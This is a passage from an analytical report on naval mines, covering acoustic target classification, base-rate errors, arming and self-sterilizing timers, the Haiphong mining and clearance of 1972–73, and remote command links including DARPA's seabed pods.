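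Hashemi and colleagues measured how much accuracy drops when a model is tested on vessels that were not in its training data. Their best model sorted sounds into four vessel types and background noise. It was right 82.6 per cent of the time when they divided the clips at random between training and testing, but 66.5 per cent when every test vessel was new to it. Guessing would have scored 20 per cent. On one older dataset, the accuracy of the same kind of model fell from 89 to 42 per cent. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a mine, because most vessels that pass it will not have been in any training set.

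They also found that doubling the number of vessels added about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound added about one. If each doubling of vessels kept adding that much, which nobody has shown, getting from 66.5 to 90 per cent would take more than nine doublings, or well over a million vessels. The world's navies have only several hundred submarines. A navy that wants to recognise submarines therefore has to work from few examples, although it may need to separate fewer types and can listen with better equipment.

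Recognising an individual vessel is harder still. Cao and colleagues trained a model on 50 vessels and tested it on other recordings of the same 50. It identified the right one 53 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent expected by chance, but was not tested on any other vessels. Tyagi tested a harder task, matching a ship that was not in the training data with an earlier passage of the same ship. The right ship came first in a quarter of 96 attempts and among the top ten candidates in about half. The share ranked first had appeared to be 41 per cent before Tyagi removed duplicate recordings of the same passage. He concludes that such a system could not identify a ship but could give a shortlist to a human analyst, which a mine does not have.

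### Performance in unfamiliar waters

A navy may lay a mine where it has few recordings, so a classifier's accuracy in new waters matters as much as its accuracy at home. Huang and colleagues report the most encouraging result. They trained their speech-based model on the Canadian recordings and tested it on passenger vessels from Vigo, where it correctly classified 80 per cent of the five-second clips and 29 of the 30 full recordings. Older types of model managed between 53 and 70 per cent. Because every test recording was of a passenger vessel, a model that called everything a passenger vessel would have scored 100 per cent. The test therefore measured how often the model recognised passenger vessels in new waters, but not how often it would mistake something else for one.

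Other results are less encouraging. Tyagi tested a system trained mainly on recordings from Brazil on the Canadian hydrophones. For seven vessels that it had never trained on, the system ranked the right ship first in one of 17 attempts. After retraining on other ships from the Canadian network, it ranked the right ship first in none, although it improved on the ships used in the retraining. Seventeen attempts are too few for a precise estimate, but there is no sign that the system's skill carried over to these seven vessels. Cao and colleagues found that extra recordings from the same hydrophones raised their best model's accuracy on vessel types from 68.1 to 69.4 per cent, while recordings from other hydrophones raised it to 68.9. Both gains were smaller than the differences between repeated runs.

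*When Big Data Becomes a Curse* (Spadon, Renaud and Aravindan, 2026) tested the simpler judgment that a ship is nearby. It used about 54,500 recordings to test detection, from a set of 908,072 from Atlantic Canada that it used to characterise the problem. The detector's score is how often it ranked a recording with a ship above one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.66 when recordings from every station were mixed together and 0.61 at stations absent from its training. Both scores are low partly because any ship within 50 kilometres counted, whether or not the hydrophone could have heard it. A mine waiting for a vessel to come close has an easier task.

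None of this work shows what methods fielded mines use. The researchers worked with civilian ships, ordinary hydrophones and computers that do not have to run for months on a battery. A naval mine can combine sound with magnetic and pressure readings and wait until a vessel is close, and the navy that builds it can draw on secret recordings. The mine may also use much simpler rules than a neural network. The published results show how hard the problem is with open data. They also show that a high accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which vessels and waters the test included.

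### Neutral and friendly submarines

The law requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from protected vessels, and this distinction depends on facts such as a ship's flag, its present use and whether its country is at war. A hull's noise and magnetism do not directly indicate any of these, so even a perfect classifier of ships could not determine whether a vessel is a lawful target. At best, a navy can infer the flag by recognising the individual vessel.

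The Red Cross considered using acoustic signatures to identify hospital ships. Eberlin writes that in theory every ship has its own signature, but owners from several countries sometimes order identical ships from one yard to save money, and those ships can sound nearly the same under different flags. A signature also changes with the ship's load, age and damage, especially to the propeller. Some experts thought a navy would need a new recording every six months. Recording a merchant ship may be impossible if its flag state has no navy or suitable equipment, and there was no practical way to send new recordings to submarines already on patrol. Eberlin concluded that signatures could probably help friendly warships recognise one another but could not protect neutral or hospital ships.

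Identifying protected ships by their sound did seem workable in 1917. Britain and Germany had agreed to send some prisoners of war to the neutral Netherlands, and the ships carrying them needed protection from submarines. Germany asked for at least two paddle steamers in each convoy, because only the noise of paddle wheels was recognisable at a distance. The method relied on giving the protected ships a sound that likely targets did not make.

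Neutral and friendly submarines cannot use that method because they resemble hostile submarines in most of the ways a sensor can measure, and are sometimes the same model. Greece and Turkey, for example, both operate German-designed Type 209 submarines, so a mine could correctly identify the type and still be unable to determine the submarine's nationality. A hospital ship can also tow a transmitter that identifies it, but a submarine that did so would reveal its position.

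A navy can record the signatures of its own submarines and perhaps those of its allies, but a neutral navy has little reason to share its submarines' signatures, which would help anyone hunt them. The mine's targeting rule therefore determines how it treats a submarine that nobody has recorded. If the mine attacks only submarines that match a list of hostile signatures, it should usually spare a neutral one, but it will also miss unrecorded hostile submarines. If it attacks every submarine except those on a friendly list, it will attack the neutral one. The second rule is more tempting for a navy that has few good recordings of its enemy's submarines, but it is more dangerous to everyone else. Published descriptions of CAPTOR do not establish which rule it used.

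### When hostile submarines are rare

A device that seldom makes mistakes can still be wrong in most of its attacks if real targets are rare. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 vessels pass through a minefield, and 10 of them are hostile submarines. The target detection device fires on 90 per cent of the hostile submarines and on 0.1 per cent of everything else. It will make 9 correct attacks and about 10 wrong ones, because 0.1 per cent of the other 9,990 vessels is 9.99. Slightly more than half of its attacks will therefore be mistakes.

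In general, if a share *p* of passages are hostile submarines, and the device fires on a share *h* of those and a share *f* of the rest, the share of attacks that are correct is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is very small, *f* has to be even smaller. An *f* of 0.1 per cent is also hard to demonstrate. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher, testers would need about 3,000 independent passages of non-target vessels with no false firings. UniqueShip, which covers seven and a half years in a busy strait, contains 4,218 vessels in total.

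A mine's errors can be concentrated on particular vessels, which an average error rate does not show. Hashemi and colleagues found that the characteristics of the individual vessel predicted their model's errors much better than its distance from the hydrophone. If a mine's errors follow the same pattern, an error rate of 0.1 per cent might mean that it misclassifies the same one vessel in a thousand every time. A mine beside that vessel's regular route would then fire the first time the vessel passed.

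### What months of waiting change

The share of passages made by hostile vessels varies greatly by place and can change while the mine waits. Across 38 deployments of recorders off Atlantic Canada, Spadon and colleagues found that the share of recordings with an AIS-reported ship within 50 kilometres ranged from 0.49 to 99.8 per cent. A mine would therefore meet very different ordinary traffic in different places, though navies do not publish such figures for hostile submarines. War also changes traffic by driving merchant ships onto other routes or keeping submarines in port.

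The table extends the invented example. Each row changes one condition from the first.

| Condition | Passages | Hostile submarines | Fires on hostile | Fires on others | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10,000 | 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Most other traffic leaves | 1,000 | 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Most hostile submarines leave | 10,000 | 1 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
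| Sensors and stored signatures age | 10,000 | 10 | 80% | 0.3% | 8 | 30 | 21% |
| No hostile submarines remain | 10,000 | 0 | – | 0.1% | 0 | 10 | 0% |

The device is the same in four of the five rows, yet the share of correct attacks ranges from 90 per cent to zero. Even if a navy tested a mine thoroughly, a single reliability figure would apply to only one pattern of traffic.

As a mine ages, marine growth can muffle its hydrophone, its batteries weaken and its electronic components drift. A mine that became less sensitive overall would miss more vessels of every kind. But if one sensor or frequency band degrades faster than the others, the pattern that the mine detects changes, and a vessel it used to reject might resemble a target. The stored signatures also go out of date. If the experts whom Eberlin cites were right that signatures stay useful for six months, a mine could keep working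 for longer than that, and its owners would have no easy way to update the library.

Waiting also gives the mine more chances to attack the wrong vessel. Suppose ten vessels pass a mine each day, none of them a hostile submarine, and the mine has a 0.1 per cent chance of firing at each one, independently of the others. The chance that it has attacked one of them is about 1 per cent after a day, 26 per cent after a month and 63 per cent after 100 days. Better sensors would slow this rise, but unless they cut the chance of error to zero, the risk keeps growing until the mine fires or stops being live.

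## Arming delays, time limits and automatic shut-off

If a mine cannot be shut off remotely, how long it stays dangerous depends on devices, mostly timers, that people set before laying it.

### From release to the arming window

The earliest safeguards protect the people laying the weapon. NavWeaps lists three on the American Mark 6 mine of 1917: a time delay, a device that held a switch open until the mine was several feet under water, and another that kept the stages of the explosive apart until it was much deeper. A small amount of sensitive explosive sets off the main charge, so keeping them apart should prevent a full explosion even if the firing circuit closes too soon. The sequence starts when the mine enters the water and ends with the mine ready to arm. A device that unlocks early endangers the minelayer's crew, while one that jams produces a dud and leaves a gap in the barrier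 that the navy doesn't know about. The share of early Mark 6 mines that exploded soon after laying is the nearest thing to a published failure rate for this stage, although NavWeaps does not attribute those explosions to the safety devices.

The arming delay normally starts at laying too. Its length shaped American plans for mining Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port. Moorer (1969), then head of the US Navy, sent the defence secretary a plan for mines that would arm after 72 hours, with a public announcement so that foreign ships could leave first. The plan also used destructors, which are aircraft bombs fitted with a fuze that responds to passing metal. Their longest possible arming delay was 24 hours, so the planners kept them out of the main channel in the first drop. Later flights could add more destructors, but no sooner than 48 hours after the first mines, so that they would not arm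 before the 72 hours were up.

When the United States mined Haiphong in May 1972, the mines armed after 72 hours with 27 foreign merchant ships still in port. The ships stayed there for the rest of the year, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Mining and Mine Clearance in North Vietnam*. That delay worked as intended, but the delay mechanism can fail. If the clock runs fast, the mine arms while ships are still on their way out, and if it stops, the mine may never arm.

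Arming delays also make mines harder to clear. Minesweepers tow gear that imitates a ship so that mines explode harmlessly behind them. A mine whose delay has not ended does not respond to this gear, and it can arm after the sweepers have left. Lieutenant McCoy, who had written the detailed sweeping instructions for Haiphong, made this point in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Mine Countermeasures* (1975).

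A mine's exterior does not show when it has become armed. A ship's safe passage does not prove that the mine is unarmed, because some mines are set to fire only after a certain number of ships have passed. If the automatic shut-off fails, the mine stays live for as long as its sensors and firing circuit work.

### How a mine stops being live

Hartmann writes that American mines of the Second World War could carry a sterilizer, driven by a clock or an electrolytic process, so that nobody would have to sweep them. The electrolytic type relies on a slow electrochemical reaction, whose speed generally varies with temperature. If a sterilizer acts early, it opens the barrier without the minelayer's knowledge. If it acts late or not at all, it leaves a live mine that looks the same as a dead one.

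A self-destruct device also uses a timer, but its timer sets off the charge. The detonation removes most of the explosive, and people can see or hear it. It also endangers any vessel nearby. If the device fails, the charge stays on the seabed with a firing mechanism in unknown condition.

A mine's battery runs down once the mine starts drawing power, and slowly even before that. When the battery is flat, an influence mine can neither sense a ship nor fire, though its explosive is intact. Battery life is an imprecise time limit, because a designer who wants the battery to last at least six months has to choose one that will usually last longer. A self-destruct device that needs power also cannot work once the battery is flat, and if a sterilizer has its own battery and that one runs out first, the mine may stay live.

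Some contact mines have no such limit because their batteries do not run down while they wait. According to NavWeaps, the horns of the American Mark 5 held a battery without its acid. When a ship's hull broke a glass container inside the horn, the acid ran into the battery, which then produced the current that fired the mine.

These outcomes differ in what they leave for the people who come afterwards.

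| What has happened | Can it attack a passing vessel? | Is the explosive still there? | Is it safe to handle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arming delay still running | Not yet | Yes | No |
| Sterilizer worked | No | Usually | Only for specialists |
| Self-destruct device worked | No | Little or none | Usually only fragments remain |
| Self-destruct device failed | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Battery ran down | No, if it needs the battery to fire | Yes | Only for specialists |

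After an encapsulated torpedo shuts off, the intact torpedo, including its warhead and fuel, remains in a buoyant container that may surface if the mooring breaks.

The agreement that ended the American mining of North Vietnam allowed for most of these outcomes. The United States undertook to make its mines harmless "through removal, permanent deactivation, or destruction", so a mine that could no longer fire could stay on the bottom. But *Mine Clearing in North Vietnam* (Scowcroft, 1973), a White House memorandum, lists more than 30 bomb-disposal specialists in the clearance force and promises advice on disposing of dud destructors after the sweep. Sweeping only sets off mines that can still respond, so a swept channel may be safe for ships but still dangerous for divers or dredgers.

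Shipowners also want evidence that the timers have worked. After the Second World War, insurers refused to cover ships trading with Japan until a technically competent organisation certified that its harbours were free of mines, according to MRFA's *The Long Tao Sweepers* (2005), a veterans' newsletter. The Japanese had been sweeping since the surrender, but others doubted that they could deal with American magnetic mines, and the US Navy finished the job only in 1947 and 1948. The newsletter does not give the number of those mines that had working sterilizers. Hartmann writes that towards the end of the war the United States laid some mines in Japanese ports that it could not sweep itself.

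### Choosing a limit before the war ends

Planners can sometimes base a time limit on something they can measure. In 1940 the British prepared to float mines down the Rhine into Germany. *Reconsidering Offensive Mine Warfare* (Richer, 2023) describes how the mines would deactivate before they reached the neutral Netherlands. The planners knew where the border was and could estimate the speed of the river. Planners have no comparable figure for a moored weapon that has to last until the end of a war.

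If the limit is too short, the barrier opens while the enemy still has submarines to send through it. If it is too long, live weapons remain after a ceasefire. Suppose each day of open barrier during the war costs *a*, and each day of live weapons after it costs *b*. Extending the limit by a day saves *a* if the war is still on and costs *b* if it is over. It is worth extending until the two expected amounts are equal, which happens when

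probability that the war has ended by the limit = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose a planner thinks the war is equally likely to end on any of the next 200 days. If a day of live mines in peacetime is as bad as a day of open barrier in wartime, the best limit is 100 days. If it is three times as bad, the best limit is 50 days.

Planners cannot reliably estimate how likely a war is to end by a given date. The navy suffers if the mines shut off too early, while merchant crews and fishermen, often from other countries, face much of the danger if the mines outlast the war. A navy that counts only its own losses will therefore set the time limit too long.

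Replenishing the minefield solves part of the problem, because a navy can then use short time limits and stop laying mines when the fighting stops. Moorer's plan called for replenishing the sea mines after about four months and the destructors after about two, or sooner if the North Vietnamese swept them. This requires being able to return to the minefield, and the United States had aircraft carriers close to Haiphong and expected to lose few aircraft. Replacing hidden weapons outside an enemy submarine base is much more dangerous, and each trip risks revealing them, so a navy has a strong reason to give encapsulated torpedoes a long life.

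### Haiphong, 1972 and 1973

The Americans planned the mining of Haiphong and its clearance together. They expected North Vietnam to demand clearance and knew that a treaty required them to deal with the mines afterwards, so they chose types that their own equipment could sweep. The U.S. Navy's *Damn the Torpedoes*, a history of American mine clearance, quotes an officer who recalled that the vast majority of the mines would self-destruct and the rest would go inert after a set time.

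Gonzales, a retired Navy mine specialist, counts 108 Mark 52 mines and more than 11,000 destructors laid over eight months in *The Forgotten History*. Gonzales also describes the rush to replace the 4,000 or more destructors that exploded during the solar storm of August 1972, over half of those laid until then. In December, with peace talks stalled, President Nixon ordered aircraft to reseed the minefields. The title of the U.S. Navy's *The Mining of North Vietnam, 8 May 1972 to 14 January 1973* (1975) puts the end of the campaign 13 days before the peace agreement. Every new mine started its own timer, so the last mines laid, not the ones from May, determined how long the waters would stay dangerous.

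The clearance force, under Rear Admiral Brian McCauley, relied mainly on the timers to disable the mines. To protect its few trained pilots, it planned its route so that helicopters swept areas where the mines had already gone inert. These areas got a "check sweep" of a few passes, and any area where mines might still be live was to get a more thorough sweep. Helicopters began sweeping the main channel on 27 February 1973. Nixon stopped them the next day because North Vietnam was slow to release American prisoners, and they resumed on 6 March. For three days nothing exploded, and American and North Vietnamese newspapers commented on it. On 9 March a helicopter's camera recorded a mine exploding, apparently the only one swept in the whole operation.

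The Navy also tested the Haiphong channel with a ship, because the lack of explosions was weak evidence to anyone who did not trust the timers. It pumped foam into an old landing ship to make it almost unsinkable, and a volunteer crew took the ship, which the U.S. Navy's salvage office called a "guinea pig", through the channel eight times.

On 17 April the United States suspended sweeping again, this time over ceasefire violations in Laos and Cambodia, but the mines kept expiring. By 13 June, when the two governments agreed to resume, every mine had passed its latest possible sterilization date, so the American negotiators could easily promise to finish by mid-July. Nixon had announced in 1972 that the mines would stay until North Vietnam released its prisoners. His government could delay sweeping to put pressure on Hanoi, but it had no way to stop the timers, or to speed them up in January,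 when peace came before some mines had expired.

The clearance cost nearly $21 million, more than twice as much as laying the mines. McCauley wrote that its objective had been "largely accomplished prior to laying the mines", when people set the self-destruct times. According to McCoy, if the roughly 11,000 mines had had no timed shut-off and their batteries had lasted indefinitely, they would have taken years to clear, with hundreds of passes over each minefield and probably heavy losses.

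McCauley also warned against drawing general lessons from the operation, because his force knew the place, type and settings of every mine. A country clearing someone else's mines has to estimate their time limits or treat them all as live.

### How many mines stay live

None of these accounts gives a failure rate for the sterilizers or self-destruct devices. McCoy states that all the mines had self-destructed or sterilized themselves by the end of the operation, but does not say how many did each.

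Judging roughly from the one explosion, the failure rate of the automatic shut-off was probably well below 2 per cent. After the solar storm, at most about 7,000 of the mines laid during the campaign were left to shut themselves off. If 2 per cent of those had failed to do so, 140 would have stayed live. McCauley considered the sweeping gear effective against destructors, which were very sensitive. Even if the sweepers had set off only one live mine in ten, they should have seen about 14 explosions. They saw one, and that mine may not have reached its time limit yet.

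This estimate has two main weaknesses. First, the Americans made only a few passes over areas where they believed the mines were already dead, and they left much of the work on inland waterways to North Vietnamese crews whom they trained and equipped. Second, it covers only devices that had spent months in the water. A sterilizer that has to work after several years faces more corrosion and a weaker battery, and Haiphong provides no evidence of how reliable it would be.

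A minefield can still be dangerous when its shut-off devices rarely fail. In another invented example, a navy lays 500 mines, each with a shut-off device that fails 2 per cent of the time. On average, 10 mines stay live. The navy then adds a second, equally reliable device to each mine, and either device can shut the mine off on its own. If the two fail independently, both fail in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the mines, and the average number left live drops to 0.2. The chance that at least one mine stays live is still 18 per cent.

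The improvement depends on independence. Two devices in the same case may share a battery, a leaking seal or a technician who enters the wrong date. If a share *β* of each device's failures comes from causes that disable both, the expected number of live mines, out of *N* mines with a failure rate of *p* per device, is approximately

*N* × (*βp* + (1 − *β*)²*p*²)

With 500 mines and a 2 per cent failure rate for each device, both devices fail in an average of 0.2 mines when *β* is zero. The average rises to about 1.2 when one failure in ten has a shared cause and to about 5 when half do. If all failures have a shared cause, the average is 10, the same as with one device.

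A bad batch of clocks could leave a whole minefield live, just as the solar storm set off many mines at once. An average of 10 live mines in a field of 500 could mean that about 10 remain live every time, or that there is a 98 per cent chance that none do and a 2 per cent chance that all 500 do. The risk to the first ship to cross is very different in the two cases.

A navy can establish the reliability of one device by testing more easily than that of a pair. To be 95 per cent confident that a device fails no more than 2 per cent of the time, it would have to run about 150 of them for the full period without a failure. To be equally confident that a pair fails no more than 0.04 per cent of the time, it would have to run about 7,500 pairs without a failure. A navy is more likely to test each device separately and multiply the two failure rates, but this assumes that the devices fail independently,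 which the navy would still need to prove.

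## Remote commands to dormant weapons and seabed pods

Unlike a timer, a remote command lets people change their minds after laying a mine, provided the mine receives the command and acts on it.

### Harbour mines wired to the shore

Coastal defenders had this kind of control more than a century ago, because their mines were close enough to connect by cable. In the United States, the Army defended harbours with "controlled" mines. Bagby (1925) explains in *Naval Mining and Naval Mines* that each mine's firing circuit led to a station on shore, and the mine could not fire until an observer there completed the circuit.

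The Coast Defense Study Group's *Coast Artillery* describes the system as it stood in 1930. Soldiers planted the mines in groups of 19, spaced 100 feet apart, so each group guarded 1,900 feet of waterway. Observers followed an approaching ship from stations on shore, using searchlights at night, and telephoned their readings to a plotting room, where soldiers marked its course on a board and predicted where it would go. The mines could explode only when the control room sent them alternating current, so a friendly ship could bump into one without setting it off while the current was off.

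A cable let a person choose each target by firing a mine when observers saw a ship near it. The Army could also let a mine fire when a ship touched it. People then controlled only when the minefield was live, and any vessel that touched a mine became the target. The Army's seabed mines could also respond to a ship's magnetism, according to the National Park Service's *Controlled Submarine Mines in Boston Harbor*.

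Observers could also ask a ship to identify itself. During the Second World War, captains had to wait for clearance before entering Delaware Bay, according to *Anti-submarine Indicator Loop stations in the United States*. The harbour control post exchanged passwords, light signals and flags with each ship, then informed the coast artillery. A submarine trying to stay hidden would not answer such a challenge.

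If the cable broke, the mines could not fire, which weakened the defence but left ships safe from them. The Army limited these minefields to water within 10,000 yards (about 9 kilometres) of the shore and up to 250 feet deep. San Francisco had 481 mines in 37 groups by 1945, but according to the California Military Museum's *Historic California Posts, Camps, Stations and Airfields*, air power had already made them obsolete. This method would not have worked for a barrier in the GIUK gap, which is much too deep and too far from shore.

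### Sending the order by sound

A mine controlled by sound needs a receiver that stays on and compares incoming sound with a stored pattern. When the two match, a switch arms, disarms or permanently disables the mine. The pattern must be distinctive enough that natural noise is very unlikely to match it.

In 2001 the National Research Council considered an acoustic link the main technology that remotely controlled minefields would need. A submarine could send the orders, and either a person or an automatic controller could decide on them. The simplest orders would switch mines on or off or sterilize them. More complex orders would update the target signatures with new intelligence. This would help keep signature libraries current but would require much longer messages. At a hundred bits per second, a ten-kilobyte signature file would take about 13 minutes to send.

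The council called remote control critical for dealing with policy and legal questions and for using mines in a crisis, and the Navy's mine warfare plan also called for it. The Navy listed a remote control programme for mines, RECO, in a 1999 guide to its programmes. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2001) shows that design began in fiscal 2000. The Navy planned to spend about $1.2 million in fiscal 2001 to finish the design, build two development models and prepare a test programme. It then cut the whole mine development budget for fiscal 2002 from a planned $3 million to zero. The document attributes the cut to the end of a different project, the successor to the Mark 67, after Australia failed to take part. It reports no test results for RECO and does not specify that the link was acoustic.

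Other trials show that parts of the task are feasible. GeoSpectrum makes a system that sends long-range acoustic messages from a buoy, and its description of the system, *LRAM*, lists trials with the British navy in 2009 and the German and American navies in 2011. Operators can control the buoy from far away by satellite, but someone has to put it in the water. Sonardyne (2022) demonstrated an acoustic command that sets off mine-disposal charges from more than 1,000 metres away. This is much easier than reaching a hidden mine, because the disposal team has just placed the receiver, knows exactly where it is and can wait nearby.

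Shallow coastal water, where navies lay many of their mines, is among the worst places for such a link. Sound reflects off the surface and the bottom, and waves, tides and marine growth cause further problems. Sojdehei, Wrathall and Dinn (2001), in *Magneto-inductive (MI) communications*, wrote that these conditions could make ordinary acoustic systems ineffective, and that mine warfare there lacked a reliable wireless channel for commands. Alternatives based on lasers and on vibrations in the seabed had had limited success. None of these accounts reports a trial in which a navy switched on or off a mine that had spent months in the sea.

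### What a lost message does

A navy that fits its mines with receivers must choose what a mine does when no message arrives. The mine can stay dormant until someone orders it to arm, like what the US calls a controllable mine, or stay armed until someone orders it to disarm.

Suppose a field contains 100 mines, and each has a 95 per cent chance of receiving any given order. The chance that all 100 receive it is only about 0.6 per cent. An order to arm dormant mines would leave about 5 dormant, which slightly weakens the barrier for the navy that laid it. An order to turn off armed mines would leave about 5 live, which endangers anyone who sails there afterwards.

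Repeating the order helps if the cause of the failure was temporary, such as a passing ship that drowned out the signal. It does not help if a receiver has failed. If a share *u* of *N* mines have dead receivers, and each transmission reaches a working receiver with probability *q*, the expected number of mines that have missed the order after *k* transmissions is

*N* × (*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *q*)*ᵏ*)

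With 100 mines, *u* at 2 per cent and *q* at 95 per cent, a single transmission fails to reach about 6.9 mines. A second transmission reduces the number to 2.2 and a third to 2.0, where it stays.

A weapon that starts dormant is safer before a war, and dormancy gives controllable mines their legal advantage in peacetime. Once the weapon receives the order to arm, though, it stays dangerous until a timer or a second order disarms it, and the second order can also fail to arrive.

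A third arrangement would avoid this. Each order could arm the mine for a limited period, say a week, after which it would go dormant unless another order renewed the permission. At a ceasefire the navy would stop transmitting, and every mine with a working clock would be dormant within a week, even if its receiver had failed. But someone would have to transmit near the minefield every week until the war ended, which would expose the sender and hint at where the mines are. An enemy who could block the signal for long enough would also make the mines go dormant. None of the published accounts describes a mine that works this way.

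| What the mine does by default | Order to arm is lost | Order to stop is lost | No order gets through at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays dormant until ordered to arm | Gap in the barrier | Stays live if already armed | Never goes live |
| Stays armed until ordered to stop | No such order needed | Stays live | Stays live until a timer or flat battery stops it |
| Arms for a limited period after each order | Gap until the next order | No such order needed | Never goes live, or goes dormant when the period ends |

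An armed mine that depends on a recall order needs a receiver that lasts as long as its firing circuit. If the receiver fails first, the mine is still dangerous and can no longer be recalled. A designer can reduce this risk by running both from one battery, or by making the mine disarm itself when the receiver stops working, although self-disarming means losing some mines from the barrier.

### Why a recall order needs a reply

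The Navy planned RECO as a one-way link. An order to stop would reduce the number of live mines, and so the expected number of ships hit, but the Navy would not know which mines had shut down. As with automatic shut-off devices, even a tiny failure rate would keep the whole field suspect. If each of 100 mines had a 99.9 per cent chance of receiving the order, there would still be about a 10 per cent chance that at least one was live, so the Navy would have to sweep the area or wait for the timers to run out.

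Mines that can reply to an order narrow the search for those that are still live. Suppose a navy orders 100 mines to switch off, and the order and the reply each have a 95 per cent chance of getting through. The navy will hear back from about 90 mines. Of the 10 or so that stay silent, about 5 never received the order and are still live, while the other 5 are off but their replies were lost. The navy cannot tell which are which, but it has about 10 places to search rather than 100. It can also repeat the order and see which of the silent mines answer.

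The reply is useful only if it reports whether the mine has disconnected its firing circuit. A mine might confirm that it received the order even though the switch that should disconnect the circuit has stuck. A reply based on a sensor on the switch would be better, though that sensor can fail too.

Replying also takes power and can reveal the mine's position, though exposure matters less at the end of a war, when the owner may want others to know where the mines are. The equipment maker GeoSpectrum offers a two-way link as an optional upgrade, and Sonardyne's disposal system has one as standard, according to Defense Advancement's *Wireless Initiation Capability for Naval Mine Disposal Launched*. But a transmitter that works for a disposal team on the day may not work after a year on the seabed.

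### Proving who sent the order

Remote control would be a liability if an enemy could imitate the orders. The enemy could order the weapons to stop and then pass through the barrier, or arm dormant mines in peacetime so that they attacked shipping and their owner was blamed.

The sender and receiver usually guard against forged orders by sharing a secret key. The sender uses the key to compute a short tag from the order and sends the tag with it. The receiver repeats the computation and ignores the order if the tags differ. A random guess at a tag of *n* bits has a one in 2*ⁿ* chance of being right, so guessing a 64-bit tag is impractical. Sending a 64-bit tag takes 6.4 seconds at ten bits per second, a plausible rate for a long-range acoustic link.

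Anyone with a hydrophone could still record a genuine order and play it back later. Each order therefore has to contain something that changes, such as a date or a running number, so the receiver can reject old orders. The mine must keep track of that date or number for months.

Someone might also recover a mine and extract its key. If all 100 mines in a field share one key, the finder could forge orders to the other 99. Giving every mine its own key prevents this, but the sender then needs 100 separate messages. Digital signatures also prevent this kind of forgery, because each mine stores only the information needed to check an order, which can't be used to create one. However, a common type of signature is 512 bits long and takes 51 seconds to send at the same rate.

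Longer messages are also more likely to arrive damaged. If each bit has a 1 per cent chance of error, a 64-bit tag arrives intact about 53 per cent of the time and a 512-bit signature about 0.6 per cent of the time. Designers can add bits that let the receiver correct errors, but these make the message even longer. A receiver that rejects every doubtful message will reject some genuine ones. If a mine stays armed until ordered to stop, it remains live each time it rejects a genuine recall order. Authentication also cannot stop an enemy from drowning out the order with noise.

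There is little public evidence on how well fielded systems secure remote commands. GeoSpectrum advertises encryption and protection against false messages, but this is a manufacturer's claim about a product that is not a mine.

### DARPA's Upward Falling Payloads

The most detailed public account of an attempt to wake equipment after years on the seabed comes from a programme called Upward Falling Payloads. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the US military, announced it on 11 January 2013. DARPA planned to leave pods on the deep ocean floor for years, wake them remotely when the Navy needed them and have them float to the surface. DARPA's *Falling Up* (2013) describes the effort as "specifically not a weapons program" and the payloads as nonlethal. A pod might release a small drone to watch an area, relay communications or act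 as a decoy.

Each system had three parts: a payload that carried out the mission once it reached the surface, a pressure-resistant container called the riser that protected the payload on the seabed and carried it up, and a communications system that delivered the order to launch. Almost half of the world's ocean is more than four kilometres deep, and DARPA expected that depth to hide the pods and make them too expensive for anyone to retrieve.

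In the first phase, DARPA funded more than ten studies of how to command the pods, protect them from the pressure and launch their payloads. As that phase ended, the programme manager, Andy Coon, said in DARPA's *Upward Falling Payloads Advances Deep-Sea Payload Technology* (2014) that it was essential to command the pods "remotely and quickly" without sending a ship.

According to DARPA's programme web page, *Upward Falling Payloads*, contractors in the second phase built risers and communications equipment, tested them at sea, and developed two sizes of drone and a kite-like, lighter-than-air payload. *Falling Up From the Ocean Floor*, a January 2016 article from AFCEA, a military communications association, names five companies and describes containers about 5 to 15 feet tall. Coon's successor, Jeffrey Krolik, told the magazine that the pods needed a power source that would keep them listening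 for the signal and still have enough energy left for the ascent. A dormant mine with a receiver has the same problem, because it also uses power to listen for an order that may never come.

In DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015), the agency planned to launch a fully working payload prototype from the deep ocean in fiscal 2016, launch a stand-in payload that had been dormant, and begin combining the pods with their communications. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) lists what the agency achieved. A full-size riser spent a short time in the deep ocean, released on command and came up. In a separate item, a long-range acoustic signal proved sufficient to wake a pod. A riser already at the surface launched a stand-in payload. The team also designed a way to send the order through an existing undersea cable.

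The list does not include launching a dormant payload or completing the full sequence from long-range signal to working drone. The programme therefore demonstrated remote waking and release from the deep, but it did not demonstrate survival for years, which was the point of the idea.

DARPA had planned a third phase of sea trials with the whole system. Instead, spending fell from $14.3 million in fiscal 2016 to $5 million in fiscal 2017, when the only remaining task was to finish analysing data from the acoustic tests. The agency requested nothing for fiscal 2018, and no published statement explains why the work stopped. DARPA may have run into technical problems, given priority to other projects or learned what it wanted to know.

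Estimates of the total cost vary. The amounts in the budget documents add up to about $50 million for fiscal 2014 to 2017. Washington Business Journal's *From undersea drones to $1M satellite launches* (2016) gives a budget of $63 million over four years, which may reflect plans from before the cuts. AFCEA describes a $22 million multiyear project, but DARPA requested that same amount for fiscal 2016 alone, so AFCEA may have mistaken one year's request for the total.

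Even complete success with the pods would have been only partial evidence that remote commands would work on mines. The pods were dormant by default, so a lost message left a drone on the seabed and endangered nobody. A pod that obeyed also confirmed it by surfacing, where it could use radio, whereas a mine that obeys an order to stop gives no visible sign. Acoustic conditions also differ between the deep ocean, where the pods would lie, and the shallow waters that worried Sojdehei and colleagues.

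DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) for a separate group of maritime projects describes an undersea navigation system that built partly on Upward Falling Payloads. It would use a few sound sources to cover an entire ocean basin, and DARPA planned to test its resistance to false signals. The same document covers Hydra, a larger programme for containers that would sit in coastal waters until someone activated them. Hydra's teams tested components in the water and a capsule that popped up to release an aircraft. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) reports that the programme was ending and its technology was passing to the Navy. Neither document gives the longest time a container had stayed under water before being activated.

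## Ships that mines hit by mistake

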